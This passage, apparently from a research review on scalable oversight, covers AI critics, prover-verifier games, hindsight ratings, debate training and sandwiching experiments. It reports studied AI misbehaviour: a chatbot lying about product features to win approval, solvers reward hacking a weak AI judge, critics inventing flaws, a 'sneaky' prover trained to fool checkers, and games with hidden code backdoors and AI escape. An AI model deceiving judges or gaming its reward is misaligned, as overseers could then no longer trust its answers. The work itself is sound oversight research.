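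A single critique did nearly as well as a full exchange. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, the successful judges' scores didn't change significantly, and their verdicts stayed the same in 94% to 99% of cases. The critic's opening had already covered whether the solution was wrong and why, and further argument rarely gave the judge anything new to check. A developer who only wants a verdict could therefore skip the rebuttals. On the code problems, adding a second consultant without a critic didn't help the judge as much as adding a critic did, so the benefit didn't come merely from more text or computing power.

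Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, though they can suggest an explanation. The successful pairings also involved the more capable models, which may have helped in other ways. The experiment measured the quality of verdicts but didn't train a model on them. Judges can test answers to code and grid puzzles step by step, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would check a critic's claims about a medical answer or a research plan. The contractors who deleted many of CriticGPT's comments evidently did some checking, but on the hard programming problems neither they nor the critic could find the bugs.

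### Training models to write answers that others can check

If critics can't always find the flaw, a developer can try to make flaws easier to see. This matters even when the reward comes from an automatic check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. It became much more accurate, but its written solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on the trained model's solutions as on less heavily trained ones. The model was never rewarded for misleading anyone, but its reward didn't depend on whether people could follow the solutions.

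Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model, which they call the prover, against a much smaller model, the verifier. The prover sometimes had a "helpful" role, in which it had to write a correct solution that the verifier would accept, and sometimes a "sneaky" role, in which it had to write a wrong one that the verifier would accept. Training went in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using known answers.
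2. The prover practises both roles against this verifier.
3. The prover's new solutions, including the wrong ones that fooled the verifier, go into the verifier's next training set.

The prover's reward compares the verifier's score for a solution with the average for its group. If V is the amount by which the score exceeds the average,

reward = V if the solution suits the prover's role, and −V if it doesn't

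while any solution that scores at or below the average gets −1. A wrong solution suits the sneaky role, so the sneaky prover earns the most for its most convincing errors. Retraining on those errors should lower b, the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong solutions, even when a capable model is trying to raise it. RLHF has no sneaky prover to look for such errors before the main model learns to exploit them.

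Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier. People also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the training used no human judgments. By the end, people judged these solutions as accurately as they judged those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. The helpful prover was also right much more often than the starting model.

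OpenAI reports that this training improved accuracy only half as much as rewarding correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at 60% with this training and 80% with rewards for correct answers alone.

The method also produced a model that was good at misleading people. In a pilot study, people became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions from one round to the next, though the researchers say the pilot may have had design flaws. The helpful and sneaky provers were one model with different instructions, so a developer who released it would have to ensure it stayed in the helpful role. However, the sneaky solutions could help train critics, whose training would otherwise depend on bugs inserted by hand.

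A verifier given 1/1,000 of the prover's computing power in initial training improved from round to round. With an even smaller verifier, at 1/10,000, training became unstable and produced weak, poorly readable solutions. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out badly chosen settings as the cause, but they suspect that some verifiers are too limited to check the work at all. If the same is true of people, readable solutions will help them only with problems they are capable of checking.

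The biggest limitation is that the training needs known correct answers, which are missing when human approval has to supply the reward. A developer would have to train the model on questions with known answers and hope that it also writes clearly when answering others. The experiment used a single set of fairly easy problems and didn't test whether that happens.

The legibility tax may be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model find the answer in its own way and training another to explain it. Kim and Lee built such a system with small models. They trained a solver for correctness, then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions for a verifier without changing the answer.

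| Model | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained for both correctness and checkability | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it preserved almost all the accuracy. Kim and Lee note that the single model in the last row may also have done worse because it couldn't reason privately before writing its solution. They didn't test whether people could check the translations. The solver was wrong 43% of the time, so the translator also rewrote many wrong solutions, and the system would help a human judge only if she could still tell that those solutions were wrong.

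### Judging after the consequences are known

Judges can also wait to rate an answer until they have seen what it led to. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that people who rate advice as soon as they receive it are rating their own prediction of how it will turn out. The adviser can influence that prediction, so training on immediate ratings rewards the adviser for raising people's expectations.

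Their main example is a shopping chatbot. It can see the features of three products, while the customer, who might need a television with 8K resolution, has to ask. If she buys a product that doesn't meet her requirement, the benefit to her counts as −1, and if she buys nothing it counts as 0. If the product does meet her requirement,

benefit = lowest price of a suitable product / price she paid

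The researchers used a larger language model to play the customers, rate the chatbot and simulate what happened after each purchase. When they trained the chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the average benefit fell below zero. In one case the chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When the simulated customers rated the chatbot after learning whether the product met their requirement, satisfaction and benefit rose together, and the chatbot admitted that no product was suitable.

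Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each shop with a chatbot trained on either immediate ratings or ratings given in hindsight. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it was suitable, and participants rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
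|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one helped them and the other on average harmed them. Ratings given at that point could hardly have taught a model which behaviour was better. With the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's first impressions also did not correlate significantly with how much they benefited. These results come from real people, but the ratings used to train both chatbots came from a language model, and the shopping tasks were simple and artificial.

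Simulated outcomes spare people the consequences of bad advice during training. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be perfect, because it doesn't take the chatbot's claims as input, so those claims can't make its forecast more favorable. This removes the reward for persuasion, but a model could still learn to recommend whatever the simulation consistently overrates. In the shopping tasks, whether each product met the requirement was also a simple fact. Simulating a medical treatment or an investment would require much harder predictions, and Liang and colleagues accept that complicated, long-running situations will need more than a simple simulated outcome.

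Real outcomes avoid the simulator's errors, but they arrive late and are often incomplete. Participants who didn't buy anything learned nothing more, so a chatbot that talked someone out of a good purchase would not have lost approval for it. A person who follows poor pension advice may not find out for decades, and the owner of the diamond vault would keep approving of her security system as long as the theft stayed hidden.

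## Do critics and debate still help once models are trained against the judge?

Most experiments on debate and critique assistance use models that have finished training, so the judge's verdicts don't change how the models argue. These experiments measure her accuracy on the arguments those models write. Once her verdicts become the reward, the models' arguments change, and training favours those that exploit her mistakes. A weakness that affected one answer in a thousand during the experiment can affect most answers after training if the model learns to trigger it.

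Training a critic adds a second way for verdicts to go wrong. The solver, the model that gives the answer, gets more reward when the judge accepts it. The critic gets more reward when she rejects it, even if the answer is correct. In the earlier example, a judge with a good critic accepted 75% of correct answers and 21% of wrong ones, an approval gap of 0.54. Suppose training teaches the critic to object to every answer, inventing a flaw when it can't find one, and the judge believes 70% of the invented flaws. She now accepts 24% of correct answers and about 10% of wrong ones. The gap shrinks to 0.14, so the solver still gets more reward for being right, but the signal is much weaker. If she believed every objection, she would reject every answer, and the solver would learn nothing from her verdicts.

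### Training debaters to win

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first gains from training on debates. The researchers used the same hidden-story setup as Khan and colleagues, with copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the debaters. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained further on human verdicts, because the ordinary version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

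At each turn, the model wrote two speeches and played out the debate from each. Training then favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side. Training did not reward the model for making the judge more accurate, but the judge's accuracy still rose by four percentage points. The trained debaters also quoted nearly twice as many words from the story.

The researchers also trained consultants in the same way, but without an opponent. After training, the judge sided with the consultant about half the time, up from 36%, but the judge's accuracy showed no clear trend. Since half of the consultants' assigned answers were correct, a and b must both have risen by roughly 14 points. If the argument for a ceiling held here, wrong answers would have caught up with correct ones, and they didn't. But the consultants' extra persuasiveness didn't help the judge either, and much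 of it was specific to that judge. When the researchers brought in another AI judge, the debaters' success with the two judges correlated at 0.98, and the consultants' at only 0.51.

In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, the judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% with separate cases for both answers side by side, and 77% with a debate. Single-turn debates, in which neither debater could reply, worked as well as longer ones. So most of the benefit came from seeing evidence for both answers, and the researchers found little sign that the debaters' refutations mattered. Because the experiment assigned each debater its answer, it could show whether verdicts improved, but not whether training on those verdicts makes a model answer correctly more often.

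### A model trained against a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a version of RLHF in which an AI judges the answers. The solver was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, and the judge could solve about 67% of them on its own. The solver started slightly below the judge's level and soon surpassed it, much as a new model might surpass the older one that supervises it.

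The researchers compared three arrangements:

- The solver writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct.
- A critic comments on the solution before the judge decides.
- The solver also replies to the critic before the judge decides.

The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. If six accepted it, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model played both roles and learned from both. The judge couldn't see the model's private reasoning in either role, and neither role could see the other's. The researchers used an answer key only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

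They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between verdicts and the truth, which is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if verdicts are unrelated to the truth and −1 if every verdict is wrong. It is closely related to the approval gap. If p is the solver's accuracy and q the share of its answers that the judge accepts,

MCC = (a − b) × √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)))

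so the MCC is positive, zero or negative whenever the gap is. A falling MCC means that the judge's verdicts are becoming a worse guide to correctness, and Kenton and colleagues treat this as their sign of reward hacking.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls while reward keeps rising |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stays close to the peak |
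| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

The critic recovered a good part of what the developer loses by using a judge instead of the answer key:

performance gap recovered = (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

This percentage is uncertain because the answer-key figure comes from a single training run. The critic would have recovered 37% of the gap if that run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. The other figures pool three runs with the judge alone and four with a critic. The researchers calculate a 99.87% probability that training with a critic has the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

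At its peak in the judge-only run, the solver was about six points more accurate than the weak judge that had supplied all its rewards, but the gain didn't last.

### Why a steady judge matters more than two points

A developer can stop at 72.6% only if she knows when accuracy peaks. Kenton and colleagues could find the peak because they had the answer key. On tasks where people need an AI judge, the developer sees only the reward. In the judge-only run, the reward kept rising after accuracy began to fall, so she would have had reason to keep training. With a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak, so she would have lost little accuracy by stopping late. The practical difference between the two methods is therefore larger than two points, and it grows the longer she trains.

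The judge's written assessments help explain the decline. In the judge-only run, they shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge increasingly repeated the solver's steps without questioning them. The solver had learned to address the judge instead of doing the mathematics. One form of this appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by the 60% mark. With a critic present, the solver didn't develop these habits, but it still took shortcuts.

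Such habits may also spread more easily than mathematical skill. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model trained with the answer key did much worse on new problems than on those it had practised. The gap was smaller for the model trained on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues conclude that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning to solve problems, perhaps because a judge has the same weaknesses on every question. If so, training on a few questions where the judge is easy to fool could affect a model's answers to many others.

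Two simpler remedies failed. In one, the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred, as people usually do in RLHF. The solver learned to exploit this judge faster than a judge that assessed single solutions, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. In the other, the solver had to write in short numbered steps, which should have made checking easier, but its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than without this requirement.

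### The critic exploits the judge too

These results depend on a word limit for the critic. In early runs without one, the critic's comments grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe the longer argument. Accuracy collapsed in these runs, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper. This resembles the extreme case in which a judge believes every objection and so gives the solver no useful feedback.

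The researchers therefore penalised comments longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. All three limits prevented the collapse. But a subtle error in a long proof may take more than 150 words to explain, so a limit that keeps the critic from overwhelming the judge can also leave too little room for a good case. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate probably leads to judge hacking by default unless the developer restricts the players.

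Despite the limit, the critic became less honest during training. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early on it often did. By the end it rarely did, because its reward rose only when the judge rejected the solution. It sometimes pointed out steps that the solver really had skipped, and sometimes quibbled over the wording of the problem or simply insisted emphatically that the solution was wrong.

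Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from the critic in principle, because after training the developer keeps only the solver's first answer from the debate. They compare the critic to a lawyer who makes the strongest case for one side whatever the truth, so that only a solid answer survives. They are less comfortable with the critic they got, which relied on many superficial tricks. The critic also has an advantage because it sees the solution before choosing its attack, while the solver has to prepare for any attack.

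A further experiment tested whether a critic that knows the truth can convince the judge. The researchers kept the solver fixed and trained critics with the answer key. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded when the judge reached the right verdict improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed its verdicts too rarely. Either way, a critic's knowledge helps little if the judge doesn't use it, which fits Elasky and colleagues' condition that the judge must check the critic's claims.

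### When the judge is weaker still

Kenton and colleagues then made the judge much weaker by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. When this judge worked alone, the solver learned to exploit it very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With the reply, accuracy nearly matched what the normal judge had achieved with a critic alone.

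The transcripts were less encouraging. When the solver couldn't reply, the critic mostly made emphatic claims about mistakes that the solution didn't contain, and the judge often believed them. When the solver could reply, it adopted the same emphatic style, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. The extra round therefore improved the verdicts, even though neither side argued as the researchers had hoped.

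With the normal judge, early runs showed no benefit from the reply. Elasky and colleagues had found the same with fixed models but left open whether rebuttals might matter in training. These runs suggest they can, at least when the judge is too weak to detect a bluff.

The weakened judge with a reply started with a lower MCC than the normal judge with only a critic, but both scores fell at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level for keeping accuracy up. This agrees with what Egashira and colleagues found for faulty answer checkers.

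The researchers also told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction both with and without a critic. With the normal judge, the solver reached about the same peak as before, presumably because solving the problem was still the easiest way to earn a reward. They call this a relatively mild test. A model that had developed a habit of deceiving people during training might be much harder to correct than one following a single instruction.

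### Worse verdicts, better answers

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which had more mixed results. Wells and colleagues also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics against a weaker AI judge, with the judge alone and the answer key as comparisons. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to make harsh, unfounded objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

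These two results can both be true. A judge who becomes stricter with every answer still rewards accuracy as long as the approval gap stays positive, as it did in the constructed example at the start. A misleading critic therefore does less harm than a misleading solver, until the judge accepts almost nothing.

The two experiments also had different starting points. Wells and colleagues used a solver, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, that could already do most of the easier problems they used. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells's team limited the solver's reasoning to 768 tokens. If so, some of the gain may have come from learning to reason within that limit. The critic also had the last turn, without a word limit like the one used at Google DeepMind. The published comparison used a single random seed, so chance could explain some of the differences between methods.

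### Selection in place of training

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment published a cheaper test that didn't require training a model. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker judge, usually a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters, scored the results. The group then calculated what would happen if the solver submitted the best-scoring of n randomly drawn solutions and the critic used the most damaging of m critiques. Changing n or m alone varies how hard one side optimizes against the judge while the other stays fixed, which ordinary training can't do as cleanly.

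Even n = 10 selects strongly for high scores, giving an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of submitting a solution from the top-scoring fifth. The group used 28 problems that Sonnet usually got wrong, drawn from competitive programming, the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and formal proofs in the language Lean.

With the judge alone, selection raised approval on the programs and proofs but lowered accuracy. On the puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 points. Adding a critic removed the harmful effect on the programs and proofs. Adding a reply from the solver improved results further on the programs and puzzles but worsened them on the proofs. The group also gave the solver extra thinking time to match the length of the debates. Debate helped more than the extra thinking on the programs and puzzles, but less on the proofs.

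Selecting stronger critiques made almost no difference to overall accuracy, though the estimate is too noisy to rule out a small benefit. Selection helped on half of the programming problems, because the better critiques contained an input that made the program fail. It lowered accuracy on one problem where even the best critic couldn't find such an input.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
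|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Competition-style mathematics | Easier competition mathematics | 28 programs, puzzles and proofs |
| Solver's starting ability | Just below the judge's 67% | Close to the maximum without a limit on reasoning | Right on 5–60% of attempts |
| Pressure on the judge | Training of solver and critic | Training of solver and critic | Selection among samples |
| Main comparisons | Judge alone, answer key | Judge alone, answer key | Judge alone, unselected critiques, longer thinking |
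| Effect of a critic | Verdicts stay accurate longer, and accuracy peaks higher and holds | Accuracy rises, but verdicts get worse | Less exploitation of the judge on programs and proofs |

The studies had different results on whether the critic has to learn. In Arcadia Alignment's study, a critic that only followed instructions was enough. In preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, critics that didn't learn did no better than the judge alone. The difference may be because a solver in training can discover, over thousands of problems, what a fixed critic misses, whereas with selection nothing carries over from one problem to the next. Selection also can't find what the model never writes. If a trick appears in one solution in 10,000, a set of 50 solutions will contain it only 0.5% of the time, but training can make it common after a few chance successes. Arcadia Alignment names this as a limitation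 and plans to compare its method with full training runs.

### AI judges and mathematics

None of these experiments had people giving verdicts during training, partly because training takes so many. With eight verdicts per answer and the 4,096 answers per update that NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Super, a developer would need almost 33,000 verdicts for a single update. Developers would have to use a model that imitates human judgment, as Arnesen and colleagues did when they trained their judge on people's verdicts. A judge trained this way could pick up people's systematic errors, and the debaters would then learn to exploit them.

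It isn't clear whether people would resist the trained critics better than AI judges do. Repeated, emphatic accusations might put people off, but in the detective-story debates, rhetoric chosen to exploit human biases swayed people's verdicts even though no model had trained on their reactions. AI judges may do better or worse than people would, since Carro and colleagues found that people became more accurate after reading debates while several AI judges did not.

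Mathematics also makes the judge's work easier in one way, because each problem has a single right answer that a capable judge can often derive for itself. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be much harder to detect on tasks that involve values or have no definite answer. But mathematics makes the work harder in another way. Their judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer, so finding an error wasn't enough. This removes some of the advantage that debate should have in theory, where exposing one error is enough to decide the outcome.

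Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current AI models, rather than people, to judge most answers when the next generation is trained, while people write the rules of the debate and audit the results. Debate training assumes that solver and critic both try to win. Models that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge, so the training has to begin before they would do so. For tasks without an answer key, the researchers suggest measuring success with a stronger AI judge that takes no part in training. That judge could make the same errors as the weaker one, since Zhou's judges shared errors even across model families.

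## What measurements would settle whether there is a ceiling?

The dispute is about how often people accept wrong and correct answers, and how both rates change as models become more capable and are trained harder against their judges.

### Four curves

A researcher could settle most of the question by plotting four things against model capability:

- people's false positive rate on questions of matched difficulty
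- the approval gap when people judge without help
- the approval gap when they have a critic or a debate
- the change in each of these as training pressure increases, meaning that the developer trains the model longer or harder against its judge

Each view of the ceiling predicts a different pattern.

| View | False positive rate | Gap without help | Gap with help | Under more training pressure |
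|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning stalls | Rises to the acceptance rate for correct answers | Falls to about zero | Falls to about zero | Both gaps shrink to zero and stay there |
| Learning reverses | Rises above the acceptance rate for correct answers | Becomes negative | Becomes negative | Both gaps keep falling past zero |
| Only uncheckable questions have a limit | Rises mainly on questions judges can't check | Stays positive on checkable questions, near or below zero on others | Same split, perhaps with fewer uncheckable questions | The split remains |
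| No ceiling | Stays level, or rises no faster than acceptance of correct answers | Stays clearly positive | Stays positive or widens | Both gaps settle above zero |

The results could also be mixed. If the gap closed without help but stayed open with it, plain RLHF would have a ceiling that critics or debate could lift.

A shrinking gap doesn't prove that a ceiling exists, because the reward favours accuracy as long as the gap is positive. Suppose the gap is 0.40 for one generation of models and 0.30 for the next. If it falls by 0.10 each time, it reaches zero in the fifth generation. If it shrinks by a quarter each time, it is still about 0.13 in the fifth generation and never reaches zero. Measurements from the first two generations would fit both patterns, and even in the fourth the predicted gaps differ by only about 0.07 (0.10 versus 0.17).

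### Sandwiching

To plot these curves, researchers need to know which answers are wrong on questions where the judges don't know. Cotra proposed an experimental design for this, called sandwiching, in 2021. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues developed it in detail and ran a first test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022).

The design uses a model that is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts supervise the model with any AI help they like, but without input from the experts. Once the non-experts think the model is reliable, the experts check whether it is. For example, people without medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature, and clinicians would then assess the advice. The non-experts face the problem everyone would face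 with a model more capable than any person, except that experts can still point out their mistakes.

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design. They used existing answer keys instead of experts, and they let the non-experts chat with the model but not retrain it. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions, either from specialist exams or about stories of roughly 5,000 words. They had five minutes for each story question.

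| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Weighted vote of the people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model answered more questions correctly than the model did when asked directly. But the results come from only four people per task, because the researchers excluded one of the five participants in each group for doing better alone than the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked. Someone supervising a model that no one can check wouldn't get that feedback. When the combined vote had maximum confidence, it was still wrong on 19% of the exam questions and 12% of the story questions.

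Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed these data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found that people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly. They suggest that some of the benefit came from a simple strategy of answering the question yourself if you know the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. This works only while people know things the model doesn't, so it should help less as models improve.

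Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They chose the questions so that the model's first answer was right for exactly three of the four, and told people that the model was usually but not always correct. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to the model, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting its first answer. Any test of oversight should therefore include this comparison.

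The approval gap, estimated from the same figures, is roughly 20 points. People chose the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's first answer was wrong, so they accepted the error about 62% of the time. Their overall accuracy implies that they accepted about 82% of the model's correct answers. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the gap may have been smaller without these corrections. The half of participants who read arguments for both answers before the conversation did better on the questions the model got wrong, but not overall.

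### When no expert can check

Sandwiching can measure a judge's errors only where someone more knowledgeable can identify them. If a model surpasses the best experts, no group of people is left to do this.

Researchers could then vary the judges' expertise. If the same kind of help lets novices judge as well as students, and students as well as specialists, it may also help specialists judge a model that surpasses them. This extrapolation fails if the model's errors beyond expert level are of a different kind.

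Another option is to use questions whose answers will become known later, such as the outcome of an unfinished clinical trial. Judges would record their verdicts now, and researchers would score them when the results came in. Researchers can also plant errors in correct work, but only errors they have thought of. None of these methods covers a case like the undetectable theft of the diamond, where the truth never comes out. A ceiling that affected only such questions would not appear in any of the four curves.

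### Oversight as a contest of skill

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how well a weaker model could oversee a stronger one, without waiting for more capable models. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it. Each model received one Elo rating as overseer and another as opponent. The difference between the overseer's rating and its opponent's gives the overseer's chance of winning, as it did for the debaters in the hidden-story experiments.

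They then related these ratings to general ability, measured by each AI's rating on Chatbot Arena. In their model, skill at a game stays flat until a player is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again once the player has mastered the game.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Effect of greater general ability | Overseer's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
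| Debate | Pick the side with the correct answer | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work with other players to find a hidden enemy among them | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a deliberately hidden flaw in a program | Opponents improve much faster than overseers | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Overseers improve, opponents hardly change | 9.4% |

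Success rates generally fall further as the gap widens. Debate has a much higher success rate than the other games, but a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time. The success rate in debate approaches 50% as the gap grows, as we would expect if the argument for a ceiling is right and judges can no longer tell the sides apart.

These rates already assume that the developer uses the best number of intermediate overseers. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Suppose an overseer has an even chance against an opponent 400 points above it in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill both as overseer and as opponent. Against an opponent only 200 points above it, the overseer would win 76% of the time. Splitting the 400-point gap into two such steps would therefore succeed 58% of the time, compared with 50%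 for a single step. Splitting it into three lowers the chance to 56%, because every step has to succeed. The calculation treats the steps as independent, but a model that gets past its overseer would then carry out the next check.

Engels and colleagues extrapolated the figures for a 400-point gap from their fitted lines, because the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart. The debates also used only 20 questions from each of four collections, and all the judges were AI models.

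Debate is the only one of the four games in which the overseer decides which of two answers is right. A low success rate at catching an AI that is pretending to escape is weak evidence of how often people would accept a bad medical answer. The backdoor code game is closer to judging answers, since a reviewer has to decide whether a program hides a flaw, but the opponent plants that flaw on purpose. The details of that game are also more reassuring than its success rate. More capable opponents won more often because they wrote more backdoors that worked, but the overseer was no more likely to miss a working backdoor if a stronger model had written it.

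Chatbot Arena ratings are also a flawed measure of ability, because they come from users' votes for the replies they prefer. If models learned to persuade people without becoming more accurate, their ratings would rise, and this would look like greater ability in the study. Researchers testing for a ceiling should measure ability by accuracy on separate questions with known answers.

Later results suggest that a single measure of the skill gap isn't enough. Elasky and colleagues measured how many programming problems each model could solve on its own. The larger Qwen model solved 73.7% and its judge 65.2%, a gap of 8.5 points. The two gpt-oss models solved 67.7% and 59.0%, a gap of 8.7 points. Yet adding a critic helped the Qwen judge and made no clear difference to the gpt-oss judge. A study of the helped gap should therefore measure how well the judge and the critic each recognise wrong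 answers, as well as how well they solve problems.

### How many judgments would it take?

A small change in the false positive rate is hard to detect. Suppose people accept 40% of an older model's wrong answers and 45% of a newer model's. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this rise, and a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. These choices contribute the values 0.84 and 1.96 to the standard formula:

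judgments per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530

All 1,530 judgments must be of wrong answers. Detecting a rise to 50% would take about 385 per model, because doubling the difference cuts the number needed to about a quarter.

The table compares this with earlier experiments. Its numbers are approximate and count each answer once. The last column shows the smallest rise from 40% that a comparison between two groups of that size could reliably detect.

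| Experiment | Wrong answers judged | Detectable rise |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy group | 40 | 30 points |
| Wen and colleagues, story questions, each version of the model | 125 | 17 points |
| Recchia and colleagues, all participants | 192 | 14 points |
| Liu, Salvi and colleagues, quiz with Claude | 1,770 | 5 points |

Wen and colleagues had enough answers to detect the 24-point rise they found in the false positive rate, but a change between one model generation and the next could be much smaller. Carro and colleagues did calculate in advance how many people they needed, and they recruited more than twice that many. But they planned for a medium-sized effect, which is far larger than a five-point change.

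The quiz comes close to the required number of judgments only if they are independent, and they may not be, because each person answered ten questions. Someone who trusts AI will tend to accept many wrong answers, so 50 judgments from her provide less information than one judgment from each of 50 people. If each judge assesses 50 answers and the correlation between her judgments is 0.05, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45, to about 5,300. Much of this increase disappears if every judge assesses answers from every model, because her leniency then affects the results for all the models.

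Measuring the approval gap takes more judgments, because the researcher must also estimate how often people accept correct answers. If that rate is 80% for both models, detecting a fall in the gap from 0.40 to 0.35 takes, per model, about 2,500 judgments of wrong answers and 2,500 of correct ones. Testing whether a critic changes the size of that fall would roughly double the number of judgments needed in each group.

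### A decisive study

A study that could settle the dispute would use at least four generations of models, preferably from one developer to minimize differences other than capability. Each generation would have three versions: one before approval-based training, one after it, and one given the same amount of training but rewarded for matching an answer key. Any further training may change how a model writes, so the third version would serve as a control, and comparing it with the second would show the effect of rewarding approval.

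All the models would answer the same questions. The judges would earn more for correct verdicts and have the time and tools that annotators normally have. Some would see only the answer, and others would also see a critique or a debate. The researchers wouldn't reveal the correct answers until the end. They would test every generation of models within the same few months, because people may grow warier of AI over time, which could hide an increase in persuasiveness.

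Four generations, three versions and two kinds of judging make 24 combinations. At about 5,000 judgments per combination, the study would need 120,000 judgments. If each judgment took ten minutes and judges earned $20 an hour, the minimum rate in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, their pay would cost about $400,000. That is expensive for a university group but affordable for a large AI company, which would also have the untrained versions of its own models. A study designed to detect ten-point changes would need about a quarter as many judgments.

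To measure the effect of training pressure, the researchers would save copies of each model during training and have people judge answers from every copy. They could follow Kenton and colleagues, who tracked an AI judge's reliability throughout training, with and without a critic, and compared both runs with one trained on correct answers. But comparing such runs after the same number of steps would be misleading. When Kenton and colleagues trained with a critic, they cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the solver's answers, so the solver had probably changed less by any given step. That could explain some of the slower decline in the judge's reliability, though not the higher peak in accuracy. Comparing copies that have moved equally far from the starting model, as Gao and colleagues did, would be fairer.

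### What could distort the result

Difficulty is the hardest thing to control, because better models make fewer mistakes, and the mistakes they still make tend to be on unusual questions. If the newest model is right 95% of the time, the researchers need about 30,600 questions to collect 1,530 wrong answers. They should start with questions that are hard for every generation of model, and group them by how often the judges can find the right answer on their own in the time allowed.

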